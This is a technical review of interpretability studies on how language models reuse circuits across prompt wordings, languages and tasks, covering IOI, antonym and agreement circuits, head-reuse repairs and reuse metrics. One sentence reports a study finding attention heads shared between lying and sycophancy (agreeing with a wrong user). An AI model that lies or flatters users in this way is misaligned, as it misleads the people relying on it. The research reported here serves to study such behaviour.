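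ACC++ begins with the components that directly affect the answer's logit. For each head among them, it ranks the incoming signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removes them in that order until the weight drops below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the heads that wrote them. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small, the resulting circuits average 154 edges between 85 nodes, where a node is a component at one position. The trace stops at MLP blocks because the method can't identify what caused a block to write its signal.

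Franco and colleagues traced circuits on IOI prompts with both name orders and 15 wordings, then grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. GPT-2 Small's circuits split cleanly into two clusters, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording. The circuits in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, instead formed many small clusters that followed the wording.

The two clusters in GPT-2 share many components and signals. Both include name-mover head 9.9, which copies the indirect object to the output. However, at the last word, the combined signals this head receives point in roughly opposite directions for the two name orders.

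Franco and colleagues interpreted these signals by having a language model describe the texts in which each one was strong. On the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at "to", which leads head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". This cue can't work when the indirect object comes first in the pair, and on those prompts the signals have more general descriptions, such as tokens that repeat or mirror an earlier element. Only 63% of the GPT-2 signals had descriptions that passed a statistical test, and they call the interpretations suggestive.

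Franco and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for the two name orders to supply the same head. But the opposite signals may be two values of the same signal. The original IOI study found that the inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name, which changes when the names switch places. A single mechanism that marks which of two positions head 9.9 should avoid could therefore also produce opposite signals. One could test this by swapping the signals between the two kinds of prompt and checking whether the head switches to the other name.

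Rai and colleagues' results for GPT-2 Small suggest that the circuits for the two name orders are at least partly different. Using the slower search that ablates each edge, they found that the circuit for prompts with the indirect object first scored only 0.54 on prompts with the other order, compared with 0.94 for that order's own circuit. In the reverse test, the other order's circuit scored 0.93 on prompts with the indirect object first, compared with 0.87 for the circuit found from those prompts. One circuit can therefore handle both name orders, although the search finds it from only one of them.

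Franco and colleagues also translated the IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced the circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used many of the same components across languages. The circuits again split first by name order and then, within each name order, by language. The model therefore seems to use some signals in every language and others in only one or two.

Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed the most. The average distance between two languages' circuits correlated with how different their syntax is (0.83) and how distantly they are related (0.88). The correlations were similar in Gemma-2 2B. But four languages make only six pairs, and three of the languages are Romance, so the correlations may mostly reflect how English differs from the other three.

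### What stays the same across wordings

Some signals can survive a much larger change of wording. A user can ask for a capital with an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") or with examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that serve both kinds of prompt. They converted each head's output directly into vocabulary tokens and searched for heads whose output names the task, such as "city" for capitals or "opposite" for antonyms. They call these lexical task heads.

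A head counted as a lexical task head for a prompt style if one of its ten strongest tokens named the task on at least 10% of the prompts in that style. The researchers used only prompts that the model answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were shared by both styles, across 17 tasks.

The two styles could share heads without sharing a signal, because the same head can write different content for different tasks. For example, head 25 in layer 16 writes "cities" on questions about capitals and "companies" on questions about who makes a product. Yang and colleagues therefore averaged the heads' activity over many prompts of one style, which removes the individual answers and leaves the task. They then patched this average, at various strengths, into prompts that contained only the country, such as "Japan:".

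The model's accuracy rose by a similar amount whether the activity came from instructions or from examples. Activity from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though related tasks share some of the heads. These results are good evidence that instructions and examples produce the same task signal. That signal explains about 10% of the model's performance on some tasks and 90% on others.

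Other task representations do depend on how the prompt presents the task. Earlier studies identified function vectors, which cause a model to carry out a task but don't translate into words that describe it. Yang and colleagues report that instructions and examples produce these vectors through mostly different attention heads. They also expect the model to recognise the task differently in the two cases, since examples don't include a description of the task.

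The shared heads may also explain why rewording a question can change the answer, because two wordings can activate the same heads to different degrees. The heads were more active on prompts that the model answered correctly, and strengthening them corrected some of its wrong answers. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" when the intended answer was "Dodge", the company that made the car. The second example is ambiguous because North Korea could be either the missile's producer or its country. Examples like this weakened the heads for producers and strengthened those for countries.

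Some evidence also suggests that individual features persist across rewordings. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, built attribution graphs in Gemma-2-2B for questions about 97 entities, including US cities, fictional characters and paintings. Each question had five wordings. In all four subject areas, the features' activation patterns had a stability score above 0.90 across the wordings. Features were most active on the same token 85–98% of the time.

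A feature can be consistently active without playing the same role each time, or any role at all. In an earlier analysis, Birardi found almost no correlation (0.02) between how active a feature was and how much it influenced the answer. Yavuz's neurons for questions about capitals were also reliably active without passing on anything specific.

Birardi also reports overlaps of 0.29 to 0.47 between sets of features. These come from 1,592 pairs of different entities, such as Dallas and Oakland, so they don't measure how much of a question's circuit stays the same when the question is reworded, although Birardi describes them as overlaps across phrasings. They do show that questions of the same form share more features in early layers than in late ones. For the questions about US capitals, the overlap fell from 0.54 in early layers to 0.29 in late layers, where features for particular answers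 are concentrated.

### How far the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study measures. Rai and colleagues compare edges and test whether a circuit reproduces the model's output. Franco and colleagues compare signals and weight them all equally, so two circuits that function in mostly the same way can count as different because of many minor differences. Yang and colleagues start with heads whose output names the task, which excludes heads that respond to the details of a prompt. Birardi measures when features are active, using graphs that hold attention fixed and therefore can't show the changes in attention that Franco and colleagues study.

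Even within one study, comparing edges can suggest that two wordings of a task use separate circuits, while testing transfer suggests that they share one. In Llama, the circuits for addition in symbols and addition in words had an edge overlap of only 0.35, lower than that of most pairs that failed to transfer in both directions. Yet each circuit was almost as faithful on the other's prompts as the circuit found on those prompts.

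The findings conflict most sharply on whether signals stay the same when the wording changes. Yang and colleagues found that the signals from an instruction and from a list of examples were interchangeable, while Franco and colleagues found different signals in sentences that only reverse two names. This may be because the studies looked at different kinds of information. A question that asks for a city still asks for a city when it is reworded, but information about where the answer appears in the prompt has to change when the answer moves.

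This would also explain why entity binding is so sensitive to position and why rewording an addition problem makes so little difference. But it can't be the whole explanation, because replacing names with letters caused transfer to fail in both directions in all three models, even though it leaves the answer in the same place in the sentence.

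## Circuits shared across languages

Translation is a harder test of sharing than rewording because it keeps the question but changes almost every token. If a model uses the same feature for "small" and the French "petit", that feature can't be detecting just one word. The IOI circuits that Franco and colleagues traced in mGPT suggest that sharing between languages is only partial.

### One antonym in three languages

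*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs have the same broad structure. Early features at the word for "small" represent its meaning, and antonym features in the middle layers respond to the request for an opposite. These activate features for saying "large", which are active regardless of the language. Other features track the language, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text, and make an answer in that language more likely.

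The groups that the researchers labelled multilingual contain 27 features, and 20 of them were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 appeared in all three graphs after pruning, which removes features with little influence on the answer. The circuits therefore look much more similar when we count active features than when we count influential ones.

The researchers then tested the graphs by swapping features in the original model. They suppressed one group and activated another in its place.

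| What they replaced | What they put in | What the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| The operation: antonym features | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small", in the prompt's language |
| The operand: features for small size | Features for heat from an English prompt about "hot" | The opposite of "hot", in the prompt's language |
| The output language: early features that detect the language | The same kind of features for another language | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

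The first two swaps are the best evidence of sharing, because features taken from English prompts also worked in French and Chinese. This shows that the features carry interchangeable signals, which is stronger evidence than overlap alone. However, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activity. The answer changed at about four times normal activity in every language, which suggests a common mechanism, but such strong interventions can push a model into behaviour it wouldn't normally show.

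The graphs hold attention fixed, so they also leave out the central step, in which the antonym features seem to turn "small" into "large" partly by changing where attention heads attend. Lindsey and colleagues chose their case studies from their successes, and they report that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### From the first layer to the last

To see whether the pattern extends beyond antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs on many topics between the three languages. At each layer, they computed the Jaccard index between the features active anywhere in a paragraph and those active anywhere in its translation. They compared this with the index for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Translations shared few features in the first and last layers and many more in the middle.

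Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice the smaller model's. The comparison covers only two models, each with its own dictionary of features, so some of the difference may come from the dictionaries. It measures which features are active but doesn't test what they do.

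In the Claude circuit, the features for saying "large" have stronger direct connections to English output words than to French or Chinese ones, which depend more on language-specific features. This could mean that the middle stage is in English, and that the model translates into it and back out.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models on different mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread across the five languages:

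score = −Σ *p*ₗ log *p*ₗ / log 5

Here *p*ₗ is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language *l*. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, average scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the output. The pattern held whether English made up 20% or 90% of the training data. It also appeared in a model trained only on the other four languages, where scores peaked in layers 5 and 6. A shared middle stage can therefore develop without English, even if a model trained mostly on English text is biased towards English.

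A four-layer model did not show this pattern, so the separation into stages may require a minimum number of layers. Circuits for predicting determiners, such as "the" and "a", also differed from the pattern and stayed mostly language-specific.

Harrasse and colleagues also found reasons why the early and late stages are language-specific. The tokenizer often broke Arabic words into small fragments, which the early layers reassembled. In the late layers, a few features were active on most tokens of one language. Switching these off and adding those of another language made the corresponding word in the new language much more likely, but further changes were usually needed to make it the top answer.

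Arora and colleagues found a similar arrangement among individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They traced the circuits that produce the opposites of six words in nine languages and looked for neurons whose attribution scores separated one language, word or subject from the rest. Neurons for particular words, such as "hot", lay in the early and middle layers, while neurons for a subject, such as temperature, appeared only in the middle layers. Language neurons were most common in the final layers but occurred at every depth, including the middle layers.

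Arora and colleagues found no counterpart to the antonym part of the Claude circuit, because no single neuron represented "antonym" across all the prompts. The model they studied might spread that operation over several neurons or carry it out in its attention heads, which their neuron circuits don't break into components.

### Early studies of grammar

The opposite of "small" is much the same idea in every language, but grammar varies. In subject-verb agreement, the verb changes to match its subject, as in "I speak" and "she speaks". Spanish has a different form for almost every person, while Swedish uses "talar" for all of them. Researchers can therefore ask whether a model uses the same circuit for agreement in every language that has it, or a separate circuit for each language.

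*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) compared how Gemma 2B processes English and Spanish sentences. Patching identified the same attention head as most important in both languages. The head's output varies mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. A neuron in the same layer's MLP block reads this signal and promotes plural verbs when its activity is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

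They then added the direction found in English sentences to the head's output on Spanish ones. The model switched from singular to plural Spanish verbs, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. The model therefore uses the same direction, as well as the same head, in both languages. The circuits differ more near the output, where a late MLP block contributes much more in Spanish. Two other Gemma models gave similar results, although in one the English direction fully reversed the Spanish verb's number only for plural subjects.

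In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared a more distant pair of languages, English and Chinese. They measured how often each attention head in BLOOM-560M contributed strongly on IOI prompts. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and an unrelated English task about verb tenses. Changing the language therefore changed the set of active heads less than changing the task did, although the 0.48 suggests that many of the shared heads are general-purpose. Path patching and tests of individual heads showed that the heads also had nearly the same roles in both languages.

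Zhang and colleagues also found similar IOI circuits in two models trained separately, one on English and one on Chinese. The models share no components, so they must have learned these similar procedures independently. A multilingual model could also learn a separate copy for each language, so finding similar procedures in two languages doesn't show that the model uses the same circuit for both.

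Their second experiment used a task that requires changing the verb's form in English but not in Chinese. Given "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct has to produce "walked". Attention heads that copy the verb mattered in both languages. When the researchers ablated the last few MLP blocks, the share of English prompts where the model's top answer was the right verb fell from 58% to 18%, while the Chinese share fell only from about 25% to 24%. The model appears to use an extra step to add the English ending, though the low starting share in Chinese makes the Chinese result less reliable.

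### Agreement in 29 languages

In August 2026, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*. They studied subject-verb agreement in 29 languages, using six models from five families, each with three to nine billion parameters. Of these languages, 24 inflect the verb for the subjects tested, and four (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish) do not. English marks only the third-person singular.

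Every prompt follows the same template, translated into each language: "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]". The researchers kept only verbs whose two forms differ in the last token. For the Spanish verb "meter" (to put), for example, "tú metes" ends in the token "es" and "yo meto" ends in "o". They ran the model on the "yo" prompt, replaced one attention head's output with its output from the "tú" prompt, and measured how far the model moved from "o" towards "es":

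recovery = (Δ(patched) − Δ(corrupted)) / (Δ(clean) − Δ(corrupted))

Δ is the logit of "es" minus the logit of "o", the clean prompt contains "tú" and the corrupted prompt contains "yo". If Δ is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after patching, the head recovers 3/6, or half, of the difference.

Doing this for every head gives a map of where agreement happens in that language. Gidi and colleagues correlated the maps of each pair of languages within the same model, ignoring the signs of the scores. The average correlation among the inflecting languages was 0.59, and this average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which two subjects they compared and the direction they patched in. The standard deviation was 0.32, so some pairs had very similar maps and others had little in common.

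Δ is always zero when both subjects take the same verb form, so for comparisons that include such cases, the researchers measured only how much patching raised the logit of the correct ending. Inflecting languages were again more similar to each other than to the non-inflecting ones. In all six models, English was closer to the inflecting languages when one of the two subjects was third-person singular, where English verbs change.

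Gidi and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on whether the task requires the same grammatical operation than on which language it is in. The English result is good evidence for this because it compares a language with itself, but noise could also explain the shift. When the verb doesn't change, both prompts have the same correct ending, so patching has little to restore and the scores may be mostly noise. Noisy maps correlate poorly with any other map, which could also explain the low similarity among the four non-inflecting languages. Comparing maps from two halves of the same language's prompts would show how much of the gap is noise.

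The study also reports that heads important in two languages attend to similar things in both, with a similarity of 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure divides attention into only three categories: the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. Even the average profiles of inflecting and non-inflecting languages, which the paper treats as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of about 0.98.

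In a smaller set of languages, larger models did not consistently share more circuitry across languages than smaller ones, and instruction tuning made no consistent difference. This differs from the Claude comparison, but that study counted active features across whole paragraphs, while this one located the heads for a single grammatical task. Sharing tended to increase during BLOOM's training.

### Moving a signal between languages

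Similar maps don't show whether the shared heads carry the same signals. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested the signals directly in 15 languages and four models. They trained a direction **a** in one language so that changing the model's activity along it alone would change the grammar of the output:

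new activity = **b** + ((**s** − **b**) · **a**) **a**

For example, **b** might be the activity on "The man near the cabinet" and **s** the activity on "The men near the cabinet". The formula changes the component of **b** along **a** to match that of **s** and leaves the rest of **b** unchanged. If **a** encodes grammatical number, the model should switch from "is" to "are". The researchers then used the same direction on sentences in other languages.

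The directions transferred for number agreement, for the gender of pronouns, and for questions such as "I know what she saw", where the verb's object has moved to the front. The effects were significantly larger than in two controls, one that paired the same sentences with unrelated words and one that applied each direction to a different construction. Transfer was weaker between languages with less similar syntax. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared 57 languages and also found that those with more similar syntax shared more of their agreement units.

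### A shared middle stage

Together, these studies support dividing the layers into three stages. Early layers assemble words from the tokens of a particular language, middle layers work largely with signals that several languages share, and late layers choose the words and endings of the output language. The boundaries between stages are gradual, and some languages share more of the middle stage than others do.

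The strongest evidence against this division would be middle-layer swaps that work within each language but fail between languages. Results so far support the division for antonyms and several grammatical tasks, but weaker transfer between distant languages suggests that part of the signal is not shared. Researchers could also ablate the middle-layer features found on French prompts and measure how much performance drops on Chinese ones. If only the French answers got worse, the model would probably have a separate mechanism for each language. If performance on unrelated tasks dropped just as much, the features would be general-purpose, and their overlap would be little evidence about translation.

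The division also assumes that the model handles language separately from content. A researcher could test this by changing the language neurons that Arora and colleagues found in the middle layers. If the answer to a question about "small" changed from "large" to the French word for "cold", those neurons would also carry part of the content.

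## The same attention heads in different tasks

A model answers a question and its translation with some of the same parts, which is unsurprising because the two mean the same thing. Sharing is less expected between tasks that have no wording, grammar or subject in common. For example, working out who received a drink and working out the colour of a pencil both require the model to pick one item from several mentioned earlier. If it does this with the same parts, a circuit found on one artificial task also explains something about many others.

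*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared these two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers of 16 attention heads. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but later work on reuse still builds on it.

### Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium

The researchers first confirmed that GPT-2 Medium has an IOI circuit like the one in GPT-2 Small. However, the negative name-movers in GPT-2 Small hurt performance by lowering the logit of the correct name. GPT-2 Medium instead has a single negative mover head, which helps by attending only to the repeated name and lowering its logit. This head contributes more to the logit difference than any other.

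Each prompt in the second task, Colored Objects, contains one solved example followed by a new question. In a typical question, the model reads a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and must name the colour of the pencil. On 1,000 such prompts, GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

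Path patching suggested that the model uses three steps:

1. Duplicate-token and induction heads act at the second "pencil" and detect that the word has occurred before.
2. Content-gatherer heads act at the last position. They attend mainly to "pencil" and "color" in the question and write what they find into the queries of the mover heads.
3. Mover heads attend to the three colour words and raise the logit of whichever one they attend to most.

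The Colored Objects circuit has the same first and last steps as the IOI circuit, and mostly the same heads carry them out. The middle step differs because the repeated name in IOI is the wrong answer, whereas the repeated word in Colored Objects identifies the object whose colour is the right answer. Inhibition heads therefore steer the mover heads away from the repeated name in IOI, and content-gatherer heads steer them towards the object's colour in Colored Objects.

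To test the middle step, the researchers stopped the content-gatherer heads from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing would give. Doing the same to three other heads from those layers left it at 49.9% on average.

### What the 78% overlap counts

For each task, Merullo and colleagues kept the 2% of heads with the largest effects at each stage of the search. The two circuits together contained 32 heads, and 25 of these were in both, which gives the paper's figure of 78% (a Jaccard index). Random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two heads, an index of about 4%.

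Each of the other seven heads is in only one circuit. The three inhibition heads and the negative mover head are in the IOI circuit, and the three content-gatherer heads are in the Colored Objects circuit.

A head counts as shared even if it matters much more to one task than to the other. For example, head 15.14 (head 14 in layer 15) is the most important mover head for colours, while head 18.5 is much more important for names. The count also depends on the cutoff, which the researchers set at 2% because that was the smallest share that included the parts they had identified for both tasks. They acknowledge that the field has no well-defined rule for whether a component belongs to a circuit, and they don't claim to have an exact measure of how similar two circuits are.

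They also examined two tasks they expected to be less similar. In one, the model gives a plausible end year for an event based on its start year. In the other, it names a country's capital. The year circuit shares 4 of its 18 components with Colored Objects and 3 with IOI. The capitals circuit shares 4 of its 16 components with both.

These figures overstate the contrast. The year and capitals circuits each include nine MLP blocks, which could not overlap with the IOI or Colored Objects circuits because the searches on those tasks covered only attention heads. If we count only heads, the Colored Objects circuit contains 4 of the 9 heads in the year circuit and 4 of the 7 in the capitals circuit. The IOI circuit contains 25 of the 28 heads in the Colored Objects circuit.

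The 78% overlap is therefore unusually high, but it isn't an estimate for a typical pair of tasks, because Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects when its solution seemed similar to that of IOI. Any two tasks are also likely to share some components, since *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found 17 that were shared by all six task circuits it compared in Llama-3.2-3B.

### Repairing the circuit

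The inhibition heads are active on Colored Objects, but they don't help. They spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, and patching them improved the logit difference slightly. The negative mover head attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, which often means a head is doing nothing.

Merullo and colleagues predicted that these heads would improve the model's answers if they attended to the right places. At the last position, they forced each of the three inhibition heads (in layers 12 and 13) and the negative mover head (in layer 19) to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours. The rest of the model ran normally.

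| Heads changed | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new errors, so it corrected 441 of the original 504.

The mover heads also changed as expected from the IOI circuit. On prompts that the model had already answered correctly, their attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7%, while their attention to the right colour stayed high or rose. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Among the model's other heads, those that had mattered more to the answer before the intervention tended to show larger increases in this contribution (correlation 0.69).

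The repair is stronger evidence of reuse than the 78% overlap, which shows only that many of the same heads matter to both tasks. The repair changed where the inhibition heads attended, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, even though it had not altered them directly. The connection between the two groups therefore works the same way on colours as on names.

The rise in accuracy is less convincing than the change in the mover heads, because pointing the negative mover head at the wrong answers would raise accuracy even in a model with no inhibition heads. That intervention can't explain the change in most of the mover heads, because those heads come before the negative mover head.

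The researchers also needed to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so the 93.7% doesn't measure what GPT-2 Medium can do by itself. The repair shows that the mover heads can respond to inhibition on this task, but the unmodified model doesn't use inhibition to solve it. A useful control would force other heads in layers 12 and 13 to attend to the wrong colours. If accuracy rose just as much, the effect would not be specific to the inhibition heads.

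Merullo and colleagues suggest that the inhibition heads act too early. The content-gatherer heads, which identify the object in question, are in layers 11 to 13, so their signal may be incomplete when the inhibition heads act. A deeper model might finish identifying the object before inhibition begins, or might have additional inhibition heads in later layers.

### Continuing digits, number words and months

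Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied more obviously related tasks, in which the model has to continue a sequence of consecutive numerals, number words or months. They put the sequence items in short sentences, such as "Chelsea born in 3. Jeremy born in 4.", to check that the model could pick them out from other words. They used GPT-2 Small and then looked for similar parts in Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads.

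They measured performance by the logit of the next item minus the logit of the last item shown. For each task, they removed components one at a time and kept any whose removal pushed performance below 80% of the full model's. They then removed important heads from the finished circuits to see how much performance fell.

| Model and head | Apparent role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
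| GPT-2 Small, 4.4 | Detects consecutive items | −33% | −34% | −73% |
| GPT-2 Small, 7.11 | Passes the sequence to the last position | −42% | −45% | −45% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9.1 | Promotes the next item | −35% | −28% | −43% |
| Llama-2-7B, 5.25 | Detects consecutive items | −29% | −21% | −13% |
| Llama-2-7B, 16.0 | Unclear | −27% | −14% | −14% |
| Llama-2-7B, 20.17 | Promotes the next item | −57% | −40% | −27% |

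In GPT-2 Small, the MLP block in layer 9 seems to be mainly responsible for finding the next item in a sequence. When the researchers converted the residual stream into tokens after each layer, the answer usually changed from the last item to the next one at this block. Removing the block from the full model cut performance by 71–84%.

Head 9.1 finds what comes next in order for both numerals and months, but it fits the numeral task better. Given a numeral, it promotes the next numeral or a higher one. Given "February", it tends to promote "third" rather than "March", so another part of the model has to convert the rank into a month.

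Lan and colleagues also tested whether each circuit transferred to the other tasks. The number-word circuit reached 87% of the full model's performance on numerals and 104% on months. The months circuit reached only 44% on numerals and 32% on number words, so number words probably require parts that months don't. The IOI circuit serves as a control. It scored below zero on all three tasks, which shows that an unrelated circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks isn't enough to perform them.

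The drops in the table may exaggerate how much the intact model depends on each head, because they were measured with most of the model already ablated. Removing head 9.1 from the full model cut performance on numerals by only 9%, compared with 35% in the circuit, apparently because other parts of the model can compensate. On months, the drop was about 44% in both cases.

In Llama-2-7B, switching off all 80 to 90 heads in any one of the three circuits made the model fail on at least 96% of simple counting sequences and 92% of two-digit addition and subtraction problems. Switching off 100 random heads made it fail on 3% of the sequences and 20–33% of the arithmetic problems. But random heads are a weak baseline, since most matter little to any task. Heads from the circuit for an unrelated task would be a better comparison.

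In a more precise test, the researchers ablated only the three Llama heads in the table and gave the model 43 word problems about months that it had previously answered correctly. It got 37% of them wrong. For example, it answered November instead of May when asked which month comes nine months after August. When the researchers ablated three random heads instead, it got 13% wrong.

### Evidence from larger models

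Research from 2025 and 2026 tests reuse in larger models with different tasks, and some of it transfers internal signals from one prompt to another. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found a small number of heads that are active when a model has to select items from a list. At certain tokens, the queries of these heads encode the selection rule, such as "is a fruit". The researchers could extract this rule from one prompt and apply it to different lists, including those in other formats and languages, and even in other tasks.

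However, the models did not always use the filter heads for tasks that need filtering. Sometimes they instead checked each item as they processed it and stored the result with the item.

Yang and colleagues corrected some wrong answers by strengthening the heads that name the task. This may be the closest counterpart to the GPT-2 repair in a larger model. Unlike in the GPT-2 repair, the researchers didn't have to specify which options were wrong. However, they repaired each task with activity from the same task, so the experiment doesn't test reuse between tasks. Unrelated tasks, such as translation, often used a different set of these heads.

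Even when two tasks share attention heads, they may share only the last step, producing the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads selected on symbolic problems also affected answers to problems in ordinary language. Both kinds of problem required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might combine the evidence or only produce the answer. The paper concludes that researchers should not assume that heads are reused in a new setting, or that they aren't.

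### Reusing a role without reusing the part

Two tasks can rely on the same role even if different heads perform it. Merullo and colleagues found signs of this in larger versions of GPT-2, where they compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task's answer. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large but none in GPT-2 XL. Four of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still copied what they attended to on Colored Objects, though they weren't among the top ten for that task. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more paths to the same result, so two tasks are less likely to rely on exactly the same heads.

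*Weight Patching* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. Six instruction-following tasks involved the same general sequence of steps, but few of the most important heads or neurons were shared by most of them. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) did find heads shared between lying and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong. In the largest models tested, these heads were enough to produce the behaviour but weren't uniquely necessary, so other heads could apparently produce it too.

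The distinction matters to anyone who wants to change a model. Switching off heads to change one task will probably damage another task that uses the same heads. If the second task uses different heads that play the same role, it may be unaffected, although what researchers learned about the first task would still help them understand it.

Comparing roles also requires labelling them correctly. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested the labels in several published circuits by swapping weights between pairs of heads. If two heads have the same role, the swap should barely change the model's output. They scored each circuit from −1 to 1 by how much more interchangeable its heads were within a role than between roles. The Colored Objects circuit scored 0.02, compared with 0.21 for IOI in GPT-2 Small and −0.28 for random groupings of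 either circuit's heads. The published roles for Colored Objects are better than random groupings, but they separate the heads much less clearly than the IOI roles do.

The roles of attention heads can differ between models too. According to *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), models with about one billion parameters use different heads to solve IOI, and even the type of attention pattern that carries the important signal varies. Heads that promote the next item in a sequence are more consistent, and researchers have found them in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and several other models.

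### The same part in a different role

Two tasks can also use the same head for different purposes. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested this in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* by changing the task but not the facts in the prompt. Each prompt gave three numbered facts, each stating whether two points were linked, and asked about the first or second fact.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the researchers left a question about Fact 1 unchanged but edited the model's activity in an early layer. They added the average difference in activity when going from questions about Fact 1 to questions about Fact 2. The models then answered as if the question were about Fact 2. The researchers also made the reverse edit, and the answer switched in all 512 cases where the two facts required different answers. After the first edit, two later heads responded most to Fact 2, and its share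 of their response rose by 69 to 97 percentage points.

Even so, the heads may always play the same role, passing on whichever fact is requested, just as a mover head copies a name in one task and a colour in another.

A change in how one head affects another is better evidence of a different role. In a test of Falcon-H1-1.5B, two prompts contained the same facts, but one asked about a direct link and the other about a two-step path. The same small change to an early head affected one later head more than twice as much for the direct link, and its effect on another changed from negative to slightly positive.

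How much the task changes one head's effect on another seems to depend on the model. Mohapatra and Bassett used small changes to an earlier head to predict how a later one would respond when a fact changed. In Gemma, measuring these responses under the current task gave 54% less error than averaging them over both tasks, but in Qwen the improvement was only 5%. Researchers who find a shared head therefore need to measure its effect on later heads in a new task rather than assume it stays the same, as Merullo and colleagues did when they checked how the mover heads responded to the repair.

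## Whether shared parts are specific to the tasks that share them

Many studies treat overlap between two circuits as evidence of a common procedure. The argument has two premises:

1. The circuits for two tasks share most of their parts.
2. Circuits share parts only when their tasks require the same computation.

If the circuits for two tasks share parts, and those parts do the same computation in both, the tasks have at least some of their procedure in common. Researchers can measure the overlap, but they usually assume that the computation is shared. A part could also appear in both circuits because the model needs it for almost everything, such as recognising words. Merullo and colleagues considered this objection to the 78% overlap they found, and replied that circuits don't always overlap. The circuit for plausible end years in GPT-2 Small has almost no heads or behaviours in common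 with the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). But one dissimilar pair can't show how often unrelated tasks share parts.

### Measuring reuse and specificity

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani tested the second premise on six tasks, using five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with two to four billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, which consists of multiple-choice science questions.

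Li and Subramani searched for circuits among the 234 to 1,188 components of each model and, separately, among its 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons. They used EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), a variant of attribution patching that calculates the gradient differently. For each prompt, they kept the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept on at least half of its 1,000 prompts.

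Their measure of consistency is reuse, the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit:

reuse = average over prompts of |*S* ∩ *C*ᵢ| / |*C*ᵢ|

Here *S* is the task's circuit and *C*ᵢ is the circuit for prompt *i*. If a prompt's circuit has 24 components and 21 of them are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 21/24, or 88%. If the search picked components at random, almost none would appear in the circuits for half the prompts, so reuse would be close to zero.

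Their measure of specificity compares the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating other circuits:

specificity gap for *A* = drop(*A*, *A*) − average of drop(*A*, *B*) over the other tasks *B*

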